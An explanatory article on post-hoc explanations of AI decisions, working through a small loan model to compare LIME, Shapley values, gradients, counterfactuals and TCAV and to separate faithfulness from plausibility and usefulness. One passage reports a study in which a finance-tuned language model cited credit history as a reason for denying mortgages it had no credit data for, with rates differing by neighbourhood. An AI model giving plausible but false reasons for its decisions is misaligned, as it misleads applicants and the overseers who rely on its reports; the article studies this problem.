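# Post-hoc explanations of AI decisions: whether they are faithful and whether they help users

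## What a post-hoc explanation is and the two questions to ask of it

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI system's decision, produced in a separate step after the system is built or after it makes the decision. It may be a list of the inputs that mattered most, a statement of what change would have altered the outcome, or a paragraph of prose. Researchers have proposed such explanations for models that approve loans, assist with diagnoses and predict reoffending.

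*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example of a letter refusing an applicant a loan. The letter puts the likelihood of credit risk at 70%, against a limit of 25%. It says the length of the requested loan counted most heavily against the application, while the applicant's credit history counted in its favour. It adds that the best step now would be to ask for a shorter loan, closer to 18 months. The applicant is one record in German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. One model made the decision, another program computed a set of numbers about that model, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, put those numbers into prose.

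Reading the letter can show whether it sounds right, but not whether it is true of the model that refused the loan or whether it helps the applicant do anything. The study rated this letter fully faithful because its statements matched the computed numbers in value, sign and rank. That check only compares the letter with the numbers, which are themselves an explanation of the model. It does not show whether the numbers describe the credit model correctly, or whether an application for 18 months would have been approved.

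In US credit law, the truth and helpfulness of an explanation both matter. Under the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, identify two purposes of this duty, which are to make lenders less inclined to discriminate and to show applicants where they fell short. The reasons must therefore be true to discourage discrimination and usable to help applicants. The legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, gives examples of reasons an applicant might benefit from knowing, such as a short residence in the area or a recent change of employment. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex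 algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

### Models, scores and black boxes

A model here is a program that turns inputs into an output, usually using settings fitted to past cases during training. Each input is called an input feature, such as the length of a loan, a word in a sentence, or a pixel in an image. Many models compute a score, a number for how strongly the inputs support some outcome, and then compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. In the refusal letter, the score is 70% and the threshold is 25%. An explanation can be about the score or the decision, and the reasons for the score can differ from the reasons for the decision.

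A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says this can happen because the function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a one-line formula can therefore be a black box to the people it affects if it is secret. A local explanation of a model covers one decision, such as the refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs.

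Early AI systems had less need for such explanations because people had written their reasoning down as rules. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that advised physicians on infections, had a rule that if an organism was gram-negative and a coccus, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program recorded each goal it pursued and each rule it tried, so it could explain a step by printing the rule in English. A physician could type WHY to see the purpose of a question and HOW to see what had established a fact. The printed rule was the same one that had produced the conclusion. A neural network has no such rules to print. It computes its output by arithmetic on the inputs and a large number of numerical weights set during training. Anyone with access can print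 that arithmetic, but its individual steps do not read as statements about a patient or a borrower.

MYCIN's traces came straight from the program's structure, so they were not post-hoc explanations in the sense above. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which can give useful information about a model without showing its mechanism. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the same distinction, saying that post-hoc accounts concern how a model behaved, and why, rather than how it functions.

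Rudin describes a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the original. It can match the original's outputs well while getting the computation wrong. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that used race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would give race as the reason for predictions the original model made without it. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short scoring rule, has a structure that a person can read as the explanation. Rudin describes such models as constrained in form, which may mean that the designer allows only a few terms or requires the output to rise whenever a certain input rises.

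A model labelled "interpretable" is not necessarily easy to understand. Lipton notes that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs testing like any other. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but observe that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version. For those models, post-hoc methods are often the only option.

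### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose a bank scores its applicants with this formula:

score = 10 + 60 × max(a, b) + 20 × c

Here a is 1 if the applicant has been in long employment, b is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not), and c is 1 if the applicant has missed no payments. Each is otherwise 0. The term max(a, b) is the larger of a and b, so it equals 1 as soon as either of them does. The bank approves any score above 50. Since only three yes-or-no features enter, four cases cover everything the model can do:

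| | Some missed payments (c = 0) | No missed payments (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither long employment nor a guarantor | 10, refusal | 30, refusal |
| Long employment, a guarantor, or both | 70, approval | 90, approval |

An applicant with all three advantages scores 10 + 60 + 20 = 90 and gets the loan. Long employment could explain the decision in the sense that it was sufficient, since employment alone would have brought the score to 70. It was not necessary, because the guarantor would have kept the score at 90 without it. The same holds for the guarantor with the roles reversed, so the two features are substitutes. If the applicant had neither, the score would fall to 30 and the loan would be refused.

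Of the three, only the payment record lowers this applicant's score when removed alone, from 90 to 70. Yet changing the payment record never turns a refusal into an approval, or the reverse. A loan officer might well find "no missed payments" the most natural reason for approving someone, but it correctly explains only part of the score, not the decision.

A true explanation of the approval is that the applicant had long employment or a guarantor, and either was enough. The trouble starts when someone asks for *the* reason, or for a ranked list of separate reasons, because neither format can express "or". Secrecy and complexity don't cause the trouble, since the whole formula is in view.

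The answer also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. This applicant is 60 points ahead of someone who scores 30 and has a clean payment record but neither of the substitutes, because of employment and the guarantor. The applicant is also 20 points ahead of someone who scores 70 and has a guarantor but some missed payments, entirely because of the payment record. Larger credit models show the same effect. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes an application whose leading adverse factor changed when the analysts changed the credit profiles used for comparison, although the applicant's record and the model stayed the same.

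In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates lenders, and its *Comment for 1002.9* allows more than one way to select the reasons for a refusal. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The two comparisons may identify different factors.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

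Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately represents how the model produced its output. Researchers disagree about how to make this definition precise, but they always judge an explanation against the model, not against the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even an accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it do not establish how the predicted phenomenon works. If a credit model penalises missed payments, a faithful explanation will include them as a factor, whether or not missed payments lead to default.

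Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is a measured improvement in what a person can do with the explanation, which is different from liking it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate dimensions of quality, but calls usefulness "utility".

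A faithful explanation can still be of little help to the person who receives it. The CFPB requires lenders to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even when the applicant cannot see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. If "age of automobile" was a real reason for a refusal, for example, the lender must disclose it but need not explain how or why it counted. An applicant could therefore receive a true reason but not understand it or know whether an older or a newer car would have helped. MYCIN had a milder form of the problem. It printed the rules it had actually used, but *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that these often served learners poorly, because the program did not record why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions.

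An explanation that is plausible but neither faithful nor useful is easier to miss. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave real mortgage applications to four small language models and asked each model to approve or deny them, choosing from nine standard reasons for any denial. They submitted each application twice, changing only the neighbourhood, from one with a large minority population to a mostly White one with a similar relative income. The prompt contained no information about anyone's credit, but one finance-tuned model still gave credit history as a reason for denial. Among applications from majority-Black areas of Georgia that this model denied both times, its reasons included credit history in 52.6% of cases with the original neighbourhood and 45.9% with the mostly White one.

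The gap between those figures is the study's evidence of unequal treatment. The lower figure may be more telling about faithfulness, because even with the White neighbourhood, the model attributed nearly half of these denials to a credit record it did not have. "Credit history" is among the most believable reasons a lender can give, and an applicant who believed it would look for mistakes in a file that played no part in the decision.

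The percentages may not hold in real lending. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the sparse applications may have led the models to rely on the neighbourhood, that the prompts did not use the models' native chat format, and that they did not test larger models. But the mismatch between the stated reason and the input does not depend on the exact rates.

People also give explanations of this kind. Lipton cites hiring and admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" or "originality" disguised racial or gender discrimination, and warns that a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy their audience may produce misleading but plausible ones. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experimental evidence consistent with this warning, from tests of training methods that steer a model through its explanations. Models with more plausible explanations did not necessarily rely less on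 shortcuts (incidental cues that happen to go with the right answer), and faithfulness improved less reliably than plausibility.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case. A system answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Their performance improves, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. A green or red light would help users just as much without looking like a reason for the answer.

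Faithfulness and usefulness therefore need separate tests, and a reader's approval of an explanation is not enough to establish either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be part of the test for faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Testing usefulness does require people, but researchers should give them a task and measure their results.

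Machine-learning researchers have given far more attention to whether explanations are faithful than to whether they help users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11% included a study with users. These figures are approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers' own reading on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and 44% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

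## How post-hoc explanations are generated

A few types of method produce most post-hoc explanations of a single decision. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Other methods highlight the parts of an image that raised a score, or test whether a model responds to a concept such as "striped".

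Several of these can be worked out by hand for the small loan model, score = 10 + 60 × max(a, b) + 20 × c. The applicant again has long employment (a), a guarantor (b) and no missed payments (c), and scores 90. Below, a feature set to 0 counts as absent.

### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest attribution comes from making one feature absent, running the model again and noting how far the score falls:

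attribution of feature i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here f is the model and x is the applicant's record. The number measures how much lower the score would be if only this feature were missing. In image work, the method is called occlusion because the researcher covers one patch of the picture at a time.

For the loan applicant, the attributions of a, b and c are 0, 0 and 20, and each is a correct answer to the question above. But employment and the guarantor did play a part, even though their attributions are zero. Removing one feature at a time misses substitutes, because removing either one alone doesn't change the result while the other remains.

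### Fitting a simple model around one decision

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one, either near one input or overall. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used way to build one near a single input, called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The program first divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It makes many altered copies with random pieces missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, meaning a constant plus a weight for each piece, and lets the copies closest to the original count most. The weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

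Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. D is the distance between a copy and the original, σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance, and Ω penalizes long explanations. The method looks for the short weighted sum that best imitates the model on inputs like this one.

An explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

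The loan model has only three features, so a program can fit the surrogate to all eight possible applicants instead of a random sample. If all eight are weighted equally, the best fit is 25 + 30a + 30b + 20c. The attributions are then 30, 30 and 20, so the payment record ranks last instead of first. The surrogate gets all eight decisions right, but its scores are all off by 15 points. For example, it predicts 105 for the applicant who scores 90.

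Weighting cases by their closeness to the applicant changes the attributions. If each missing feature halves a case's weight, as happens in LIME's formula with straight-line distance and one setting of σ, the attributions become 20, 20 and 20. If each missing feature cuts the weight to a quarter, they become 12, 12 and 20. A fit to only the applicant and the three cases with one feature missing gives 0, 0 and 20, the same as single removal. So σ, a setting applicants would not hear about, determines whether the payment record ranks first, ranks last or ties with the other features.

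Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, and suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits. An explanation can also fail because it divides the input into the wrong pieces. For example, no list of present and absent patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting procedure introduces its own uncertainty, which a single list of weights does not show.

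### Sharing out the score with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to a model's features under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The idea is to start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time, and credit each with the rise in score when it arrives. Since the order matters, the method averages over all possible orders:

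φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The fraction with factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The loan model's three features can be added in six orders. Long employment adds 60 points in the three orders where it comes before the guarantor and nothing in the other three, so its average contribution is 30 points. The guarantor's average is also 30, and the payment record adds 20 in every order. The three averages add up to 80, the difference between the applicant's 90 points and the 10 points of someone with none of the features.

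That exact sum is one of three properties that Lundberg and Lee require of an attribution. The second is that features missing from the input get zero. The third is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. They prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. But they assume that an explanation should add up this way, and that assumption is the problem for the loan model.

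Their evidence from people has a similar limit. They told 52 people about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved, the same "max" rule as in the loan model, and asked how much credit each man deserved. With scores of 5, 4 and 0 and a profit of $5, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. People's answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to the other methods' values. People who knew the whole rule evidently found the split reasonable, which supports its plausibility, but someone who did not know the rule could not work it out from the split.

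### Why the same applicant gets two rankings

Single removal ranks the payment record first because it only measures the effect of removing one feature from a complete application. Employment and the guarantor can substitute for each other, and when one is removed, the other is always still there. Shapley values also count the orders in which one of the two is added before the other, when it is worth the full 60 points. The equal-weight surrogate also covers applicants who have only one of the two.

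Each set of attributions, plus its constant, forms a formula for predicting scores. Comparing each formula's predictions with the real model's scores for all eight applicants shows its errors.

| Method | Formula | Score for this applicant | Errors over the eight cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 70 + 20c | 90 | 60 points in two cases, none in six |
| Shapley values | 10 + 30a + 30b + 20c | 90 | 30 points in four cases, none in four |
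| Equal-weight surrogate | 25 + 30a + 30b + 20c | 105 | 15 points in all eight |

The errors total 120 points in every row. In any formula of this kind, employment and a guarantor together must add the sum of what each adds alone. In the loan model, each adds 60 points alone, but the two together also add only 60. This leaves an error of 60 points among applicants with a clean record and another 60 among those without one. The methods distribute the error differently, but no choice of weights can reduce the total.

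An applicant can infer little about the bank's model from the Shapley row. A second bank that actually used 10 + 30a + 30b + 20c would also give this applicant a score of 90 and the same Shapley values. Yet someone with long employment and nothing else would be approved at the first bank with 70 points and refused at the second with 40. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the general point that readers learn nothing new about a model from common local explanations if they make no assumptions, or only weak ones, about what kind of function it is. The explanations become informative once the reader knows that the model is simple or changes smoothly.

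### Gradients, integrated gradients and heat maps

Methods for neural networks often use the gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes as a feature increases slightly. It takes little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives it for every feature. The gradient shows which features would move the score most if they changed slightly.

A yes-or-no feature can't change by a small amount, so computing a gradient for the loan model first requires a version that accepts values between 0 and 1. One choice is 10 + 60(a + b − ab) + 20c, which matches the original for all eight applicants. Its gradient for the applicant scoring 90 is 0, 0 and 20, the same values as removing one feature at a time. Replacing c with c² would leave all eight scores unchanged but double the payment record's gradient to 40, because the gradient depends on how the model scores in-between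 values that no applicant can have.

Gradients also vanish where a model levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

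attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The baseline represents the absence of input, for example an all-black image. In the smooth loan model, the gradient for long employment falls steadily from 60 at the baseline to 0 at the applicant, so its average is 30. The three attributions are 30, 30 and 20, which add up to 80, as the Shapley values do.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can assign credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it alone limits the output at every point on the line from the baseline. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients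 was the only method to satisfy certain axioms, or required properties, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples. It gives four new sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies. Users still have to decide whether to accept those axioms.

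For photographs, a number for each pixel is hard to read, and Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, produce a coarser heat map. A convolutional network, the kind they explain, builds a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of one class score, such as "dog", with respect to every cell of each map in the last convolutional layer, and averages it over the map to get that map's weight. It then adds the weighted maps together and sets negative totals to zero:

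heat map = max(0, Σ weightₖ × mapₖ)

In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result was a 14 × 14 grid, which the program enlarges and lays over the photograph. In a picture containing a cat and a dog, the map for "dog" covers the dog and the map for "cat" covers the cat. They report that the maps look much like those from occlusion but take a small fraction of the computation. The grid shows roughly where the evidence was, but not whether the network responded to the dog's ears or its fur.

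### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who wants a different answer next time may have little use for a share of the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose statements of the form: you were refused because your income was £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have received the loan. To find one, a program leaves the model alone and searches for a changed input x′ that minimises

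λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score the applicant needs and d is the distance from the original input x. The program raises λ until the new score is close enough to y′. Repeating the search from different starting points can produce several answers.

For example, an applicant with a clean payment record but neither long employment nor a guarantor scores 30 and is refused. Adding either one raises the score to 90 and reverses the decision. Both are single changes, so there is no unique smallest counterfactual. If the lender reports only one of them, its explanation is true, but the applicant may spend years building an employment record when a relative would have signed as guarantor.

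For the applicant who scores 90, the smallest change that leads to refusal is losing both employment and the guarantor. The explanation "You would have been refused with neither" conveys that the applicant needed one or the other, which the attributions could not express, but it leaves out the 20 points for the payment record.

When features have different units, which change counts as small depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, and searched for changes that would bring each predicted grade to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With ordinary squared distance, the search produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible, and an exam score of 45.9. The researchers then used a distance that divides each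 change by how much that feature typically varies between students and adds up the results. With this distance, the search left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

In Wachter and colleagues' table, the counterfactuals for the two Black students also changed race to white, which is direct evidence that the predictions depended on race. But as they point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, the counterfactual "find a guarantor" does not show that employment was irrelevant.

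The search also changes each feature as if the others would stay the same. An applicant who reaches £45,000 by moving to a better-paid job also resets their length of employment, and may still be refused. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification because accurate causal models are hard to build, and because independent changes suit a person who is checking a file for errors. The simplification is less suitable for advice about what to do next.

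### Testing for a concept

People often want explanations in terms of concepts that are not among a model's inputs. For example, a user may want to know whether stripes affect an image model's zebra score, but the model receives only pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a test for this called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The user collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. A program runs both sets through the network, records the numbers inside one layer, and finds the direction in those numbers that best separates the striped examples from the random ones. For each zebra photograph, it then checks whether shifting the layer's numbers slightly in that direction would raise the zebra score.

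TCAV score = share of zebra photographs whose zebra score would rise

A score of 0.9 would mean that stripes raise the prediction for nine zebra photographs in ten, but the score does not measure by how much. Any set of photographs yields some direction, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The result describes the whole class of zebras and cannot explain the prediction for a single photograph.

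### What "absent" means, and other hidden choices

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods as ways of simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise the effect. Each of these choices can change how the features are ranked, but a chart of attributions rarely shows which choices were made.

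Removing an input usually means replacing it with another value, because most models cannot run with an input missing. LIME greys out patches of an image, and integrated gradients often uses an all-black image as its baseline. With that baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels no credit, even in a photograph of a black cat, because they match the baseline. In the loan example, 0 stood for absence. If the baseline is instead the earlier comparison applicant, who had a guarantor but some missed payments, the Shapley values change from 30, 30 and 20 to 0, 0 and 20.

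Correlated features create a further difficulty. Lundberg and Lee define an absent feature by averaging the model's output over people who share the features already present. In practice, programs often simplify this by filling in the missing features as if they were independent of the rest. Suppose a bank gives applicants a score of 70 if they have a guarantor and 10 if they don't, and half of them have one. The file also records whether the bank holds a guarantor's phone number, which is true exactly when there is a guarantor, but the score doesn't depend on this entry. An applicant with a guarantor scores 30 points above the average of 40. Under the original definition, the guarantor and the phone number get 15 of those points each, since either one implies the other. Under the simplified version, the guarantor gets all 30 and the phone number gets none.

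Both answers have drawbacks. The original definition credits a feature that is not in the formula. By the same arithmetic, race could receive credit in Rudin's example of a rearrest model that never uses it. The simplified version credits only features in the formula, but it requires running the model on people who cannot exist, such as an applicant with a guarantor's phone number and no guarantor. A complex model may behave oddly on such cases because its training data included nothing like them.

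### One common form, and how often the methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular attribution methods each fit a linear model g to the original model f by minimising the average error over a neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in how they create the neighbourhood and in whether they measure error by comparing the outputs or the slopes of f and g. LIME, occlusion and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, delete features and compare outputs. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, make small additions to the input and compare slopes. Integrated gradients also compares slopes, but scales the input down towards zero. Grad-CAM does not fit this scheme.

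Explanation methods sometimes disagree because they measure different quantities, not because one of them is wrong. In the model 2x with x = 5, the gradient is the slope, 2, while integrated gradients give the contribution, 10. Han and colleagues found the same difference in a linear model that predicted countries' life expectancy. Gradients and SmoothGrad recovered the model's weights, while the other methods they tested recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs.

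Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest error any linear model could achieve over all inputs. For the loan model, that minimum is 15 points (last row of the table above). There is therefore no best explanation until someone specifies which neighbourhood matters. Han and colleagues recommend deletion methods for yes-or-no inputs and gradients or SmoothGrad for continuous ones. Credit files often contain features with several separate values, such as the number of existing loans, and none of the eight methods suits these.

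Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how far six methods differ on real data. They compared how the methods ranked the seven features in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, when explaining a neural network's predictions. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other, as the common form would predict. Disagreement was greater on German Credit, which has 20 features.

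The explanation methods agreed less on text. When a network sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

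Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used post-hoc explanation methods, and 21 had often found that different methods gave conflicting explanations. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked instead for differences in the top features, their order or their signs. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

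In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners chose which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it appeared, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave were based on a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, which amounts to choosing by plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The samples are small, but participants did not appear to share a procedure.

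*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which may make the models easier to explain. But agreement is weak evidence that explanations are faithful, because methods can make the same mistake. Gradients and single removal agree perfectly on the loan applicant, yet both give zero to the two features that decided the case.

### Methods in current use and their cost on large models

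The standard toolkit has changed little. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) offers eight attribution methods for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Seven are established, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients. The eighth is a newer form of SHAP that also gives numbers to combinations of features. Such numbers address the loan model's difficulty, since 10 + 60a + 60b − 60ab + 20c reproduces all eight scores, and the −60 for the pair shows that the two advantages overlap. However, they make explanations longer, because twenty features have 190 pairs for a reader to make sense of.

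Researchers also apply the same methods to different kinds of data with little adjustment. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) note in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* that most techniques started with images and text and were later adapted to tables such as credit files. LIME is among the most widely used, but researchers have mostly assessed it on images.

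Limited computing power restricts which explanations are practical for a large model. Exact Shapley values require a result for every combination of features, which means eight for the loan model, 128 for COMPAS and over a million for German Credit. Krishna and colleagues computed all 128 for COMPAS but used 3,000 samples per applicant for German Credit. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that adding the pixels one at a time in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas integrated gradients need 20 to 300 gradient computations. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a thousand decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from an image network.

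Deletion also takes a lot of computation on long prompts, since removing each word of a 1,000-word prompt in turn takes 1,000 further runs. Gradients avoid most of this computation but require access to the network's internals, which a company that sells a model over the internet may not give its customers. Language models also have more outputs to explain than classifiers. A classifier produces one score for each class, while a language model computes new scores for every word it writes, and each word could have its own attribution.

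EvalxNLP is limited to classification, and its demonstration explains a text classifier much smaller than today's leading language models. It uses a large language model, Llama 3.3, to turn the attribution scores into prose for readers who find them hard to follow. Dhaini and colleagues chose not to have Llama 3.3 generate its own explanation of the classifier's decision, which might be unfaithful.

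## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced its output, but this definition does not specify how to test for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers mostly devised their own tests, often a new one for each paper. They reject judging faithfulness by people's approval, which measures plausibility, or by comparing an explanation with the reasons that human annotators marked as correct. When a model gets an answer wrong, a faithful explanation has to include whatever led to the error, which an annotator would not mark as a good reason.

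Some programs learn to write explanations from examples written by people. They may write exactly what a person would say, but nothing guarantees that their explanations match the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They think the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning.

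The tests they surveyed rest on three assumptions, which they state but do not defend. The first is that the parts of an input contribute independently. The loan model, score = 10 + 60 × max(a, b) + 20 × c, violates this assumption, because long employment (a) adds 60 points for someone without a guarantor (b) and nothing for someone with one. The second is that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. The applicant with all three advantages would score 90 with or without the guarantor, but employment is essential to that score only when there is no guarantor. A correct explanation should therefore change between the two cases, and a test based on this assumption would count the change against it. The third assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, also fails, as the next example shows.

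Jacovi and Goldberg also object to classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies the model and a researcher can always find inputs where it departs from it. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a range of inputs. The formula behind the loan applicant's Shapley values, for example, is exact for applicants who have both long employment and a guarantor, or neither, but 30 points too low for those who have only one. Calling the formula "unfaithful" would be correct but wouldn't show the bank where it is wrong or by how much.

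### Same outputs, different steps

Suppose two programs implement the loan formula. The first checks for long employment, adds 60 points if the applicant has it, and checks for a guarantor only if not. The second checks for a guarantor first, adds 60 points if there is one, and checks employment only if there isn't. Both give every applicant the same score. For the applicant who has both long employment and a guarantor, the statement "the 60 points came from your employment, and the program never checked for a guarantor" is true only of the first program.

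Different programs can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so a record of inputs and outputs cannot show which program is running. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it agrees with the model's observable behaviour, meaning its inputs, outputs and text. It is mechanistically faithful if it agrees with the internal causal steps that produced the output. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They call the mechanistic kind "explanatory" and observe that post-hoc methods typically aim only for the behavioural kind. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines faithfulness for neural networks. Under its definition, an explanation must supply intermediate values for each layer, and it is faithful to the extent that these closely match the network's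 own values over some set of data, so matching the outputs with a different algorithm is not enough.

If models that make the same decisions are assumed to reason the same way, a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. A method would fail this test if it correctly reported that two loan programs made the same decisions by reading different fields.

The order of the checks matters to an auditor who wants to know which fields the program consulted, but not to an applicant who wants to know what would change the result.

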